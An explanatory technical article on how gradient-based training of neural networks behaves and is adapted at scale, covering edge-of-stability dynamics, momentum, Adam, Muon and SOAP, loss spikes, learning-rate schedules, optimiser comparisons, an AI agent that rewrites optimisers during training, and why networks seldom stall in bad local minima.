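The two-parameter loss ½(a² + 10b²) has a sharpness of 10, so η must be below 0.2. With η = 0.21, each step multiplies a by 0.79 and b by −1.1. Starting from (a, b) = (10, 1), the loss falls from 55 to 17.7 over the first five steps because a is shrinking, then rises without limit as b grows in size.

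### What happens in a network

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured sharpness during full-batch training in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With η = 0.01, the limit was 200. The sharpness rose to this limit, and the parameters began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature. About 215 steps later, the oscillation was large enough to make the loss spike.

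The loss then resumed falling, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above, whereas on a quadratic the run would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues call the rise in sharpness "progressive sharpening" and the regime that follows the "edge of stability". They found the same pattern in convolutional networks and in a small Transformer trained on text. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness typically dropped at the end of training.

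In another run, cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps made the sharpness start rising again immediately. It stopped rising only at the new limit, so the larger step size must have been holding it down.

A small enough η would keep training within the guarantee, but training would take many more steps. For a VGG network, a standard image classifier, Cohen and colleagues followed the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along that path. To keep it below the limit throughout, η would have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, training took 329 steps.

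They also tried resetting η to 1 divided by the current sharpness at every step, which maximises the fall in loss that the descent lemma guarantees. The loss fell at every step, but training was much slower than with η fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness.

### One cycle of instability

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, show one run in detail. They trained a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on part of CIFAR-10. The step size was again 0.01, and the sharpness reached the limit of 200 around step 2,900. Training then went through a repeating cycle:

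1. The sharpness passes 200, and the parameters oscillate more and more widely along the sharpest direction.
2. The oscillation grows large enough to raise the loss.
3. The sharpness drops quickly to below 200.
4. The oscillation shrinks, the loss recovers, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

Around step 3,600, the second-largest eigenvalue also reached 200, and the parameters began to oscillate in two directions at once, then later in three. When several directions are unstable, the motion is often chaotic, but the curvature in each still stays close to the limit.

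### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the drop in sharpness to a term that the usual quadratic approximation leaves out. Suppose the parameters are a distance x from a central point w̄, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

where S is the sharpness at w̄ and ∇S lists its slopes, one per parameter. The term xSu causes the oscillation. It changes sign whenever x does, so it largely cancels out over two steps. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of w̄ and doesn't cancel. Because gradient descent subtracts the gradient, this term always pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation.

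The loss ½(10 + a)b² is a simple example. The curvature along b is 10 + a, and the slope for a is ½b², which is never negative. Any oscillation in b therefore lowers a, and the curvature falls with it. With η = 0.21 the limit is 9.52, and a run from a = 0 and b = 1 goes as follows:

| Step | b | Curvature along b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | −1.10 | 9.90 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 9.77 | 6.87 |
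| 4 | 1.27 | 9.46 | 7.65 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 8.85 | 4.12 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 8.59 | 0.92 |

The oscillation grows until the curvature drops below 9.52 at step 4, and then it dies away.

In a real network, progressive sharpening counteracts this by raising the curvature. Subtracting 0.02a from the example loss has a similar effect, because the slope for a becomes ½b² − 0.02. The curvature then rises while b is between −0.2 and 0.2, and falls otherwise. Damian and colleagues showed that a simplified version of this system follows the same equations as a classic predator-prey model. The oscillation and the sharpness rise and fall in turn, and neither grows without bound.

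They also proved that gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable.

### Averaging out the oscillation

In the central flows paper, Cohen and colleagues gave up on following each swing and modelled the running average of the parameters instead. With one unstable direction, their central flow is the smooth path given by

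dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½V∇S(w))

where V is the average of x², the squared size of the oscillation. While the sharpness is below the limit, V is zero and the flow is the path of infinitely small gradient steps. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, only one value of V will hold it there:

V = 2⟨−∇L(w), ∇S(w)⟩ / ‖∇S(w)‖²

In the example with the extra −0.02a, this gives V = 0.04, or an oscillation of 0.2 on either side. When several directions are unstable, V becomes a matrix that describes the oscillation in all of them together.

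In the Vision Transformer run, the central flow stayed close to the actual parameters, while the path of infinitely small steps drifted away from them. The flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. The smoothed loss is higher than the loss along the flow by V/η, because the parameters bounce between the walls of a valley while their average moves along its floor.

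Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along the central flow. The bumps in the real loss curve therefore come from the oscillation, and the underlying progress is steady. However, the flow leaves out the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness above the limit. In the two-parameter example, raising a is the only other way to lower the loss, so progress stops at the edge of stability, but a real network has many other directions in which the loss can fall.

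The derivation of the flow is informal, and the main evidence for the flow is how well it predicts experimental results. The experiments covered six kinds of network, but all were small and trained on the full batch, because the flow takes a lot of computation. Its predictions get worse with very large steps, with cross-entropy loss, and with functions with kinks. The analysis doesn't yet cover momentum or random batches.

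### Which assumption fails

The descent lemma is still true at the edge of stability, but its condition that η is below 2/β fails. The sharpness there is about 2/η or slightly more, and β is at least as large as the sharpness, so the guaranteed decrease is zero or negative. The bound of 2βΔ/ε² steps to a nearly flat point also no longer applies, because its proof adds up these guaranteed decreases.

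It is still possible to calculate exactly how much a step changes the loss. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, uses the identity

L(w + d) − L(w) = −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr)

where d is a gradient descent step and r is the average curvature along it, with more weight on the part near the start. For the earlier step from (10, 1) to (9, 0) with η = 0.1, ‖d‖² is 2 and r is 5.5, which gives the correct fall of 14.5.

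The loss therefore falls whenever r is below 2/η, even if the sharpness is above 2/η. This is why the two-parameter loss fell at first with η = 0.21, which gives a limit of 9.52. The curvature along the first step was only 5.5. Later steps were mostly along b, and the curvature along the sixth was 9.68, above the limit.

Adding up the identity over a whole run gives

average r = 2/η − 2(total fall in loss)/(sum of squared step lengths)

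where longer steps count for more in the average. If the loss falls by 10 in total and the squared step lengths add up to 1,000, the average curvature is within 0.02 of 2/η. A run whose parameters keep moving while its loss stays bounded must therefore have an average curvature close to the limit.

The identity explains only part of the edge of stability, although Litman presents it as the origin. It explains why the average curvature ends up near 2/η in a run that never settles, but not why neural networks get sharper until they reach that level. On ½w² with η = 0.1, the squared step lengths have a finite sum, and the average curvature stays at 1, far below the limit of 20. Litman also notes that the result doesn't predict how long training stays near the limit or how fast the loss falls there.

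### Proofs of convergence at the edge

Other recent work proves that gradient descent can converge even when it starts at or above the limit. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studied losses of the form l(xy), where the model's output is the product of two parameters. Many pairs (x, y) give the best output, and the minima with larger x² + y² are sharper.

When training starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the output first settles into jumping between two values, one on each side of the best value, while x² + y² slowly shrinks. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the jumps die away and training converges, usually with a final sharpness just under that limit. The proof requires 3(l‴)² to exceed l″l⁗ at the minimum, where the marks count derivatives. Binary cross-entropy meets this condition, whereas earlier proofs mostly covered losses similar to squared error.

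Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extended the argument to any number of parameters. Overparameterised networks typically have a continuous set of minima, and the theorem applies when gradient descent starts near one of them with η exactly equal to 2 divided by that minimum's sharpness. If there is a single sharpest direction and a few other conditions hold, gradient descent converges to some minimum in the set.

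The descent lemma can't show this, because it needs η to be strictly below the limit. But Gan's theorem describes only the last part of training, when the parameters are already close to a minimum. It also requires a certain combination of third and fourth derivatives to be positive, which seems to hold in practice, though no theory explains why. Gan also lists the cause of progressive sharpening as an open problem.

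### The loss can level off while the weights keep moving

Many of the guarantees for non-convex losses are that the gradient eventually becomes small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested this by training ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset. They used SGD with an initial step size of 0.1, which they divided by ten after every 30 passes through the data. Between these cuts the loss levelled off, but the gradient of the full loss stayed about the same length.

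Training for longer with a smaller step size still didn't shrink the gradient. With η fixed at 0.01 for 300 passes, there was no clear progress after about 50. Smaller step sizes led to larger gradients. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way on a collection of Wikipedia articles. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient did go to zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual theory may still describe networks that can fit all their training data, but not those that can't.

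Their simplest example is the loss 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, for which β is 100 and the limit on η is 0.02. With η = 0.01, gradient descent converges to a stationary point. With η = 0.04, it ends up cycling among a few points, and the gradient never goes to zero. The loss jumps from step to step, but its average over time stabilises.

Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent*, point out that gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, and that there may be no flatter one nearby. There may even be no suitable stationary point. In some networks, normalisation layers cancel out any change in the overall scale of certain weights. If the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinking those weights always lowers the loss, so the gradient can't be zero unless those weights are all zero.

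Zhang and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for this situation, without requiring the loss to be smooth. For fully connected networks trained with weight decay from small enough initial weights, the average change in loss per step tends to zero. This is mainly because the weights stay in a bounded region, so the loss is bounded too. If the loss always lies between 0 and 5, its net change over a million steps is at most 5. The theorem doesn't show that the final loss is low, or even that its average settles on one value.

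They also proved that if the expected loss has stopped changing but the gradient isn't zero, a large enough cut in the step size will lower the expected loss at the next step. This fits the drops in loss they saw after each cut when training on ImageNet.

For some purposes it may not matter that the weights keep moving. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that some properties of the learned function can settle into a stable distribution even when the weights don't.

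### SGD, momentum and adaptive methods

SGD has no single sharpness limit that depends only on η. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that its sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, but that larger steps and smaller batches both lead to flatter regions. A rough calculation with the noisy version of the descent bound suggests why. If c is the curvature along the steps and σ² is the average squared length of the noise, the expected loss stops changing when

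c = (2/η) · ‖∇L‖² / (‖∇L‖² + σ²)

Without noise, this is the usual limit of 2/η. If the noise is as large as the gradient, it is only 1/η. The calculation assumes the curvature is the same in the directions of the noise and the gradient, which needn't be true.

Individual SGD steps also behaved much like full-batch steps at the edge of stability. Some raised the expected loss and others lowered it, but a smaller step or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) observed similar dynamics in small-batch training.

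Momentum changes the 2/η limit on sharpness because each step carries over a fraction m of the one before. In the standard version the limit is (2 + 2m)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice m = 0.9. In Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, it is about 1.36/η for the same m. The sharpness rose to the predicted level in both cases. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a single correction to the 2/η rule for methods that, like momentum, combine current and past gradients.

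Adaptive methods such as Adam also rescale the gradient during training, so their limit applies to the rescaled curvature. In their central flows paper, Cohen and colleagues studied RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They defined its effective sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian multiplied by the step size, so the limit is 2. In their full-batch experiments, the effective sharpness rose to 2 and stayed there.

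Oscillation lowers the effective sharpness of RMSProp in two ways. It pushes the parameters toward flatter regions, as in plain gradient descent, and it makes the gradients larger, so RMSProp takes smaller steps. In a simplified version with one step size for all parameters, the effective step size at the edge of stability averages 2/S, the largest stable value at the current point. The oscillations reflect the curvature over many steps, so the method adapts to the sharpness S without computing it.

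At the edge, raising the learning rate η pushes the parameters more strongly toward flatter regions. It doesn't directly lengthen the steps of the simplified method, because the oscillations still keep the effective step size near 2/S. In the experiments, a higher learning rate often slowed training at first but sped it up later, once the parameters had reached regions where larger steps were stable.

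## How is the basic method changed to train the largest models?

Engineers still train the largest models by following local slopes, but they no longer use the raw gradient for each update. They average the gradient over recent steps, rescale it to allow for uneven curvature, and change the step size during the run. Muon, the update rule used to train several of the largest open models, needs between half and nine-tenths as much training as the older AdamW to reach the same loss, depending on who measured it and how.

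### Why uneven curvature slows training

In the earlier loss ½(a² + 10b²), η must be below 0.2 for b, the steep direction, to converge, although a, the shallow direction, would converge with any η below 2. The best compromise is η = 2/(1 + 10), which multiplies a by 9/11 and b by −9/11 at every step. Starting from (10, 1), a takes 23 steps to fall below 0.1.

The condition number, κ, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 10 here. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with the best fixed step size multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to κ.

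Momentum reduces this to the square root of κ. It keeps a running total u of past gradients, in which older ones fade by a factor m per step:

u ← mu + ∇L(w)

w ← w − ηu

With m = 0.9, u grows to 10g if the slope stays at g, but its size settles at only about 0.53g if the slope alternates between g and −g. Momentum therefore lengthens the steps along the shallow direction and damps the swings across the steep one. On the example loss, with m = 0.27 and η = 0.23, both parameters fall below 0.1 in 10 steps, even though the method would diverge at this η without momentum.

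These are the approximate numbers of steps needed to shrink the error a thousandfold, with the best settings for each method:

| κ | Gradient descent | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 million | 3,500 |

### A separate scale for each parameter

Adam deals with uneven slopes more directly, by giving each parameter its own step size. It keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the slope g and one of its square. With typical settings for language models, the update is

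u ← 0.9u + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − ηu/√v

with a tiny constant added to √v to prevent division by zero. If a slope stays at 10, u is 10 and √v is 10, so the parameter moves by η. If it stays at 0.001, the parameter also moves by η. If it alternates between 1 and −1, u is only about 0.05 in size while √v is 1, and the parameter barely moves. AdamW, the version that most language models have used, also shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step, which is its form of weight decay.

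Separate scales help only when the steep and shallow directions line up with individual parameters. Rotating the example loss by 45 degrees gives 2.75p² − 4.5pq + 2.75q². The valley has the same shape and the same κ of 10, but p and q now have equal curvature, so per-parameter scaling can correct little.

One remedy is to rotate the gradient before rescaling it. Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA describe one such method, SOAP, in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). For each weight matrix, SOAP keeps running averages of how the gradient's rows and columns vary together. It uses these to rotate the gradient into roughly uncorrelated directions, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. Like Adam, SOAP is a form of preconditioning, which means transforming the gradient before the step to even out the curvature. It uses considerably more memory than AdamW.

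### Muon and the weight matrix

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, a simpler matrix method, in 2024. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, so the slopes for those weights form a matrix G of the same shape. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If a few singular values of G are much larger than the rest, a plain gradient step changes the layer mostly along the corresponding directions.

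Muon makes all the singular values equal. It applies momentum, writes the result as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and drops Σ:

M ← mM + G

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values of 4 and 2. Muon replaces it with the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1. Adam without its running averages would keep only the sign of each entry, giving a matrix of four ones. Its singular values are 2 and 0, so this update doesn't change the layer's response to the input (1, −1).

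Finding U and V exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead rescales M so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats

M ← 3.4445M − 4.7750(MMᵀ)M + 2.0315(MMᵀ)²M

This uses only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Each round turns a singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, singular values of 1 and 0.01 both end up at about 0.70. Liu, Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that ten rounds gave a more accurate result but did not improve training.

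### Steepest descent with other measures of distance

These rules look unrelated to gradient descent, but Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) obtain gradient descent, sign descent and the basis of Muon from one formula in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*. As before, the step δ minimises the linear model plus a penalty on distance,

⟨g, δ⟩ + ‖δ‖²/(2η)

but ‖δ‖ can now be any measure of a step's size that counts as a norm. Write δ = −ru, where u has size 1 and r is the length of the step. The expression becomes −r⟨g, u⟩ + r²/(2η). It is smallest when u is the direction with the largest possible ⟨g, u⟩ and r is η times that value.

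The best direction depends on how one measures size. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3):

| Size of a step | Best direction | In the example | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared changes | The gradient, scaled to length 1 | (0.67, 0.22), (0.22, 0.67) | Gradient descent |
| Largest change to any weight | The sign of each slope | (1, 1), (1, 1) | Sign descent |
| Largest factor by which the update can stretch an input | UVᵀ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | Muon without momentum |

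In the first case, r is η times the length of the gradient, which gives the usual step −ηg. Sign descent and Muon normally leave out the factor that depends on the gradient's size, so η alone sets the length of their steps.

In *Modular Manifolds*, Bernstein (2025) makes the choice of distance an explicit part of optimiser design. Liu and colleagues argue that Muon's measure of distance suits weight matrices because a change to a matrix matters through its effect on the layer's outputs. This is a reasonable motivation, but it doesn't prove that Muon will train models faster.

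All of these methods remain local. SOAP and Muon use only the current gradient and averages of earlier ones. Neither computes second derivatives, although Khona and colleagues call them "higher-order optimizers". On the earlier loss with two valleys, sign descent with small steps from −0.5 also ends up near −1, for the same reason as gradient descent. When Islamov and colleagues measure sharpness with the norm that matches each method, they find that the methods also reach their own version of the edge of stability.

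### Muon with a trillion parameters

When Liu and colleagues trained larger models on more data, Muon's lead over AdamW shrank and the weights kept growing. Adding weight decay solved this. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, Muon was faster at first without weight decay, but with weight decay it reached a lower loss than either AdamW or Muon without it.

Liu and colleagues also rescaled the updates, because the size of the entries in UVᵀ depends on the matrix's dimensions. The entries are about 1/64 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and larger in smaller matrices. Multiplying each update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side makes its entries typically about 0.2, close to those in AdamW's updates. The two methods can then share a learning rate, which helps because AdamW still trains the parameters that don't act as ordinary matrices.

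Moonshot then used Muon for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, described in *Kimi K2* (2025). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Its attention layers score how relevant each token is to each other token. In an earlier test run with 53 billion parameters, the largest of these scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that often leads to sudden jumps in the loss.

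The remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the scores whenever the largest score passes 100. If the largest score reaches 400, for example, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. With QK-Clip, Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest score stayed at 100 at first and came down by itself after about 30% of the steps.

Developers have since used Muon to train larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Muon trained most of the weights in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, while AdamW trained the rest, including the embeddings and the output layer. Kimi (2026) trained Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with "Per-Head Muon", which treats each attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) as a separate matrix.

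### Clipping and loss spikes

Gradient clipping is an older protection against sudden large steps. If the gradient is longer than a limit c, clipping shrinks it to length c and keeps its direction. If c is 1, a batch that produces a gradient of length 50 has no more influence than a batch that produces a gradient of length 1.

Clipping biases the average gradient. Suppose one parameter's slope is −1 on nine batches out of ten and 11 on the tenth. The average is 0.2, so the parameter should decrease. Clipping the slopes to a limit of 1 changes the average to −0.8, so training increases the parameter instead. Clipping does little harm if it is rare or if the large gradients are mostly noise, but in this example the occasional large gradient is a real part of the average.

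Clipping also can't remove a cause of instability inside the network. DeepSeek's engineers could recover from loss spikes by returning to an earlier saved version of the model, but the spikes came back. They traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing of tokens to experts seemed to make worse. Two changes helped:

- When a spike occurs, the software goes back a short way and for a while chooses experts using slightly older parameters. This adds about 20% to the training time while it is active.
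- The network limits certain internal values to the range from −10 to 10.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes it as an open question why these two fixes work. Like QK-Clip, they came from watching large runs go wrong, and all three change the network or its weights in ways that don't follow from the gradient.

### Why the step size rises and then falls

The step size normally starts near zero and rises over a short warm-up. For the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, the warm-up lasted 2,000 steps out of more than 400,000. Warm-up helps partly because Adam's averages are unreliable at the start. The standard version of Adam corrects for the averages starting at zero, so the first step moves almost every parameter by the full η, in a direction determined by one noisy batch. The curvature may also be too high at first for the step size used later.

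After warm-up, many teams hold the step size constant for most of the run and then reduce it. Kimi K2's step size stayed at 0.0002 for 10 trillion tokens, then fell to 0.00002 over the next 5.5 trillion. The loss usually drops quickly during this reduction, as it did after each cut in the ImageNet runs described earlier.

In 2024, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proposed the river valley explanation, which compares the loss surface to a steep-sided valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. Large steps move the parameters downstream faster than small steps do, but they also let noise push the parameters farther up the sides.

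The loss 5b² − 0.01a is a simple example, with the river along a and the valley sides along b. Suppose that the measured slope for b includes noise with a variance of 1:

| η | Fall along the river in 100,000 steps | Extra loss from bouncing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

If a run uses η = 0.1 for 100,000 steps and then switches to 0.01, nearly all of the extra 0.05 in loss disappears within about 20 steps. Following the river at the larger η would take almost 5,000 steps to lower the loss by the same amount. But a run that used the smaller η from the start would still be far upstream. On this account, the sudden drop during decay mostly reveals progress that the large steps had already made.

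Larger batches also reduce the bouncing. Both DeepSeek-V4 models started with small batches and increased them, to 94.4 million tokens for the larger model.

### How much faster are the new methods?

Muon has a clear advantage over plain SGD, and it grows with the amount of data. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) tried seven learning rates for each method on a language model with about 100 million parameters. As the training data increased, the part of the loss that more data can remove fell faster with Muon than with SGD.

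The comparison with AdamW is harder. Liu and colleagues found that Muon needed only about 52% of the computation AdamW did to reach the same loss. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested such claims by comparing AdamW with ten other optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped, then used the trends to choose settings for the largest.

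Much of the reported advantage of new optimisers over AdamW came from poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers compared their methods against AdamW with settings based on the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many claimed for new optimisers. Copying settings from one optimiser to another is also unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

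With careful tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were matrix methods such as Muon and SOAP, but their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.3 or 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon was the best with moderate amounts of data, while SOAP and another matrix method, Kron, did better than Muon when there was much more data per parameter.

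Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers by loss could reverse while the learning rate decayed. This may be because one optimiser is further down the river valley but higher up its side, so its loss is higher until the steps shrink. Comparisons should therefore use the loss at the end of training.

The downward trend can't be reliably extended to a trillion parameters, because batch size matters too. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens, while a similar study that ranked Muon lower relied mainly on batches of 0.1 million or fewer. Wen and colleagues think this difference explains most of the disagreement. Khona and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on batches of up to 100 million tokens, and found that AdamW got worse at the largest batch sizes while Muon and SOAP held up. The reason may be that noise is the main limit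 with small batches. Larger batches average out more of the noise, which leaves uneven curvature as the main limit, and preconditioning reduces that unevenness.

That study matched the typical update size across optimisers instead of fully tuning each one, so some of AdamW's disadvantage could come from its settings. Still, Kimi K2 used batches of 67 million tokens, so the NVIDIA experiments are closer to how the largest models are trained than the experiments behind the 1.1 figure.

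Muon's extra computation slows training too little to cancel even a small gain. On a model of Kimi K2's design, NVIDIA measured 1,029 trillion useful operations per second on each chip with Muon and 1,051 trillion with AdamW, a difference of about 2%. Muon also needs less memory, since it keeps one running average per weight instead of two. However, even if Muon reaches the same loss sooner, it may produce a different network, because the optimiser can affect which solution training finds.

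### An optimiser that an AI agent rewrites

All the rules so far are fixed before training starts, including the formula Adam uses to change its step sizes during a run. *Towards Dynamic Interleaving Optimizers* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that switches between existing optimisers during training. Like Bayesian optimisation, the method relies on surrogate models, in this case to predict how well each optimiser would do from the current parameters.

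Bai, Liang and colleagues went further in *Reactive Optimizers* (October 2026). Their system, OPAL, uses an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to monitor training and rewrite the optimiser's source code during the run. The agent can give each group of parameters its own update rule, create a new schedule, or respond to a loss spike.

The agent can use information that a fixed local rule doesn't. Adam's averages summarise recent slopes, whereas the agent can compare the behaviour of different layers, look back over the run, and draw on what its own model learned about training networks. Each step still depends on gradients from backpropagation, but the agent decides how to turn them into updates, as DeepSeek's engineers did when they responded to loss spikes.

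Bai and colleagues tested OPAL on tasks for which nobody had tuned a recipe. They started with a well-studied task, training a language model with 162 million parameters on English text, and either changed the language to Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz or cut the batch size to a quarter of the original. OPAL matched or beat the best of five existing recipes in each case. It also improved two image generators. It lowered the FID score of one, LightningDiT, from 2.18 to 1.83, where a lower score means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

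A test on Amharic text shows how much of the gain ordinary tuning could provide. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode a sentence, so lower is better:

| Method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Standard recipe with the best learning rate found by a search | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that improved recipe | 80.73 |

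Searching over one setting did slightly better than the agent, and the agent then added only 0.16 bits to that improvement. But the search required several complete runs, while OPAL needed one. This would matter most for very large models, which are too expensive to train repeatedly. However, Bai and colleagues' main language experiments used a model thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2.

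## Why does training a large network seldom stall in a bad local minimum?

Nobody has a complete explanation. Extra parameters seem to help a lot, because they can turn bad minima into saddles, and theorists have proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in extremely wide networks. Those proofs don't cover large language models. A language model's loss usually keeps falling until its developers stop training, but nobody knows how far the final loss is above the lowest the network could reach.

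A local minimum is bad, or "spurious", if its loss is higher than the global minimum's. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) note in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that in practice, SGD from a random start almost never gets stuck in one. Yet theory gives good reasons to expect such minima. They cite a proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that training neural networks is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method can always succeed unless P = NP. Even a single unit can have many bad minima on a badly chosen dataset, and in high dimensions a random start then almost certainly leads to one of them, according to earlier work that Safran and Shamir (2017) review in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*.

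### Are most stationary points saddles?

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argue in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddle points are the main obstacle in large problems and that bad minima are rare. At a typical minimum, the loss curves upward in every direction. If the sign of each curvature were an independent coin flip, one stationary point in 1,024 would be a minimum in a problem with 10 parameters, and about one in 10³⁰ in a problem with 100.

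The coin-flip comparison leaves out the loss at each point, so Dauphin and colleagues rely on a 2007 result by Alan Bray and David Dean about random Gaussian functions. At a stationary point of such a function, the Hessian's eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution, whose centre is lower when the loss is higher. For a semicircle of radius 1, half the eigenvalues are negative if the centre is at 0, about 20% if it is at 0.5, and none if it is at 1 or more. Almost all minima therefore have a loss close to that of the global minimum.

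Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. They located stationary points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles. Points with a higher loss did have a larger share of negative eigenvalues, but the distribution of eigenvalues wasn't a semicircle, and many were close to zero. Such saddles have wide plateaus around them, where slow progress can look like a local minimum.

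Symmetry between hidden units also creates saddle points in networks. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so exact gradient descent never separates them. Dauphin and colleagues describe earlier studies in which hidden units stayed nearly alike for a long time, then separated along a direction of negative curvature.

A network's loss is not a random function, though, and Dauphin and colleagues themselves ask whether the theory applies to it. Counting stationary points also doesn't show where gradient descent will end up. Suppose that each of 100 parameters has its own copy of the two-valley loss w⁴/4 − w³/3 − w², and the total loss is the sum. There are 3¹⁰⁰ stationary points and 2¹⁰⁰ minima, so only about one stationary point in 4 × 10¹⁷ is a minimum, and almost all the others are saddles. If each parameter is equally likely to start above or below 0, about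 half of them settle in the shallower valley. Almost every run therefore ends in a bad minimum, with a loss around −154 compared with −267 at the global minimum.

### Linear networks have no bad minima

Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that for a linear network (one that only multiplies by matrices) with squared loss, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. This holds for any depth and any widths.

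The loss ½(vw − 1)² illustrates the reason. It is a convex function of the product vw. If v isn't zero, a small change in w can move the product either way, so the point can't be a minimum unless the product is already 1. The same is true of a small change in v if w isn't zero. The only other candidate is (0, 0), which is a saddle.

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extended the result to any convex, differentiable loss, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. If the loss is convex but not differentiable, a linear network can have bad local minima.

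These results apply to stacks of linear layers, which have little practical use because they can represent only linear functions, and a single layer could represent the same functions with a convex loss. Kawaguchi also covered nonlinear networks, but only by assuming that whether a unit is active does not depend on the input. This assumption is drastic, since real hidden units are useful because they respond to the input.

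### Small nonlinear networks do get stuck

Safran and Shamir showed that a nonlinear network can have bad minima even when a perfect solution exists. Their network sums the outputs of n ReLU units, each computing max(t, 0), where t is a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs were Gaussian, and the targets came from a similar network with k units, whose weight vectors were perpendicular to each other and had length 1. When n = k, the first network can copy the second exactly and reach zero loss.

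They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes up to 20. Some runs stopped at a loss above 0.01, and a computer then checked whether a true minimum lay nearby. At a distance t from the stopping point w, in any direction, the loss is at least

L(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

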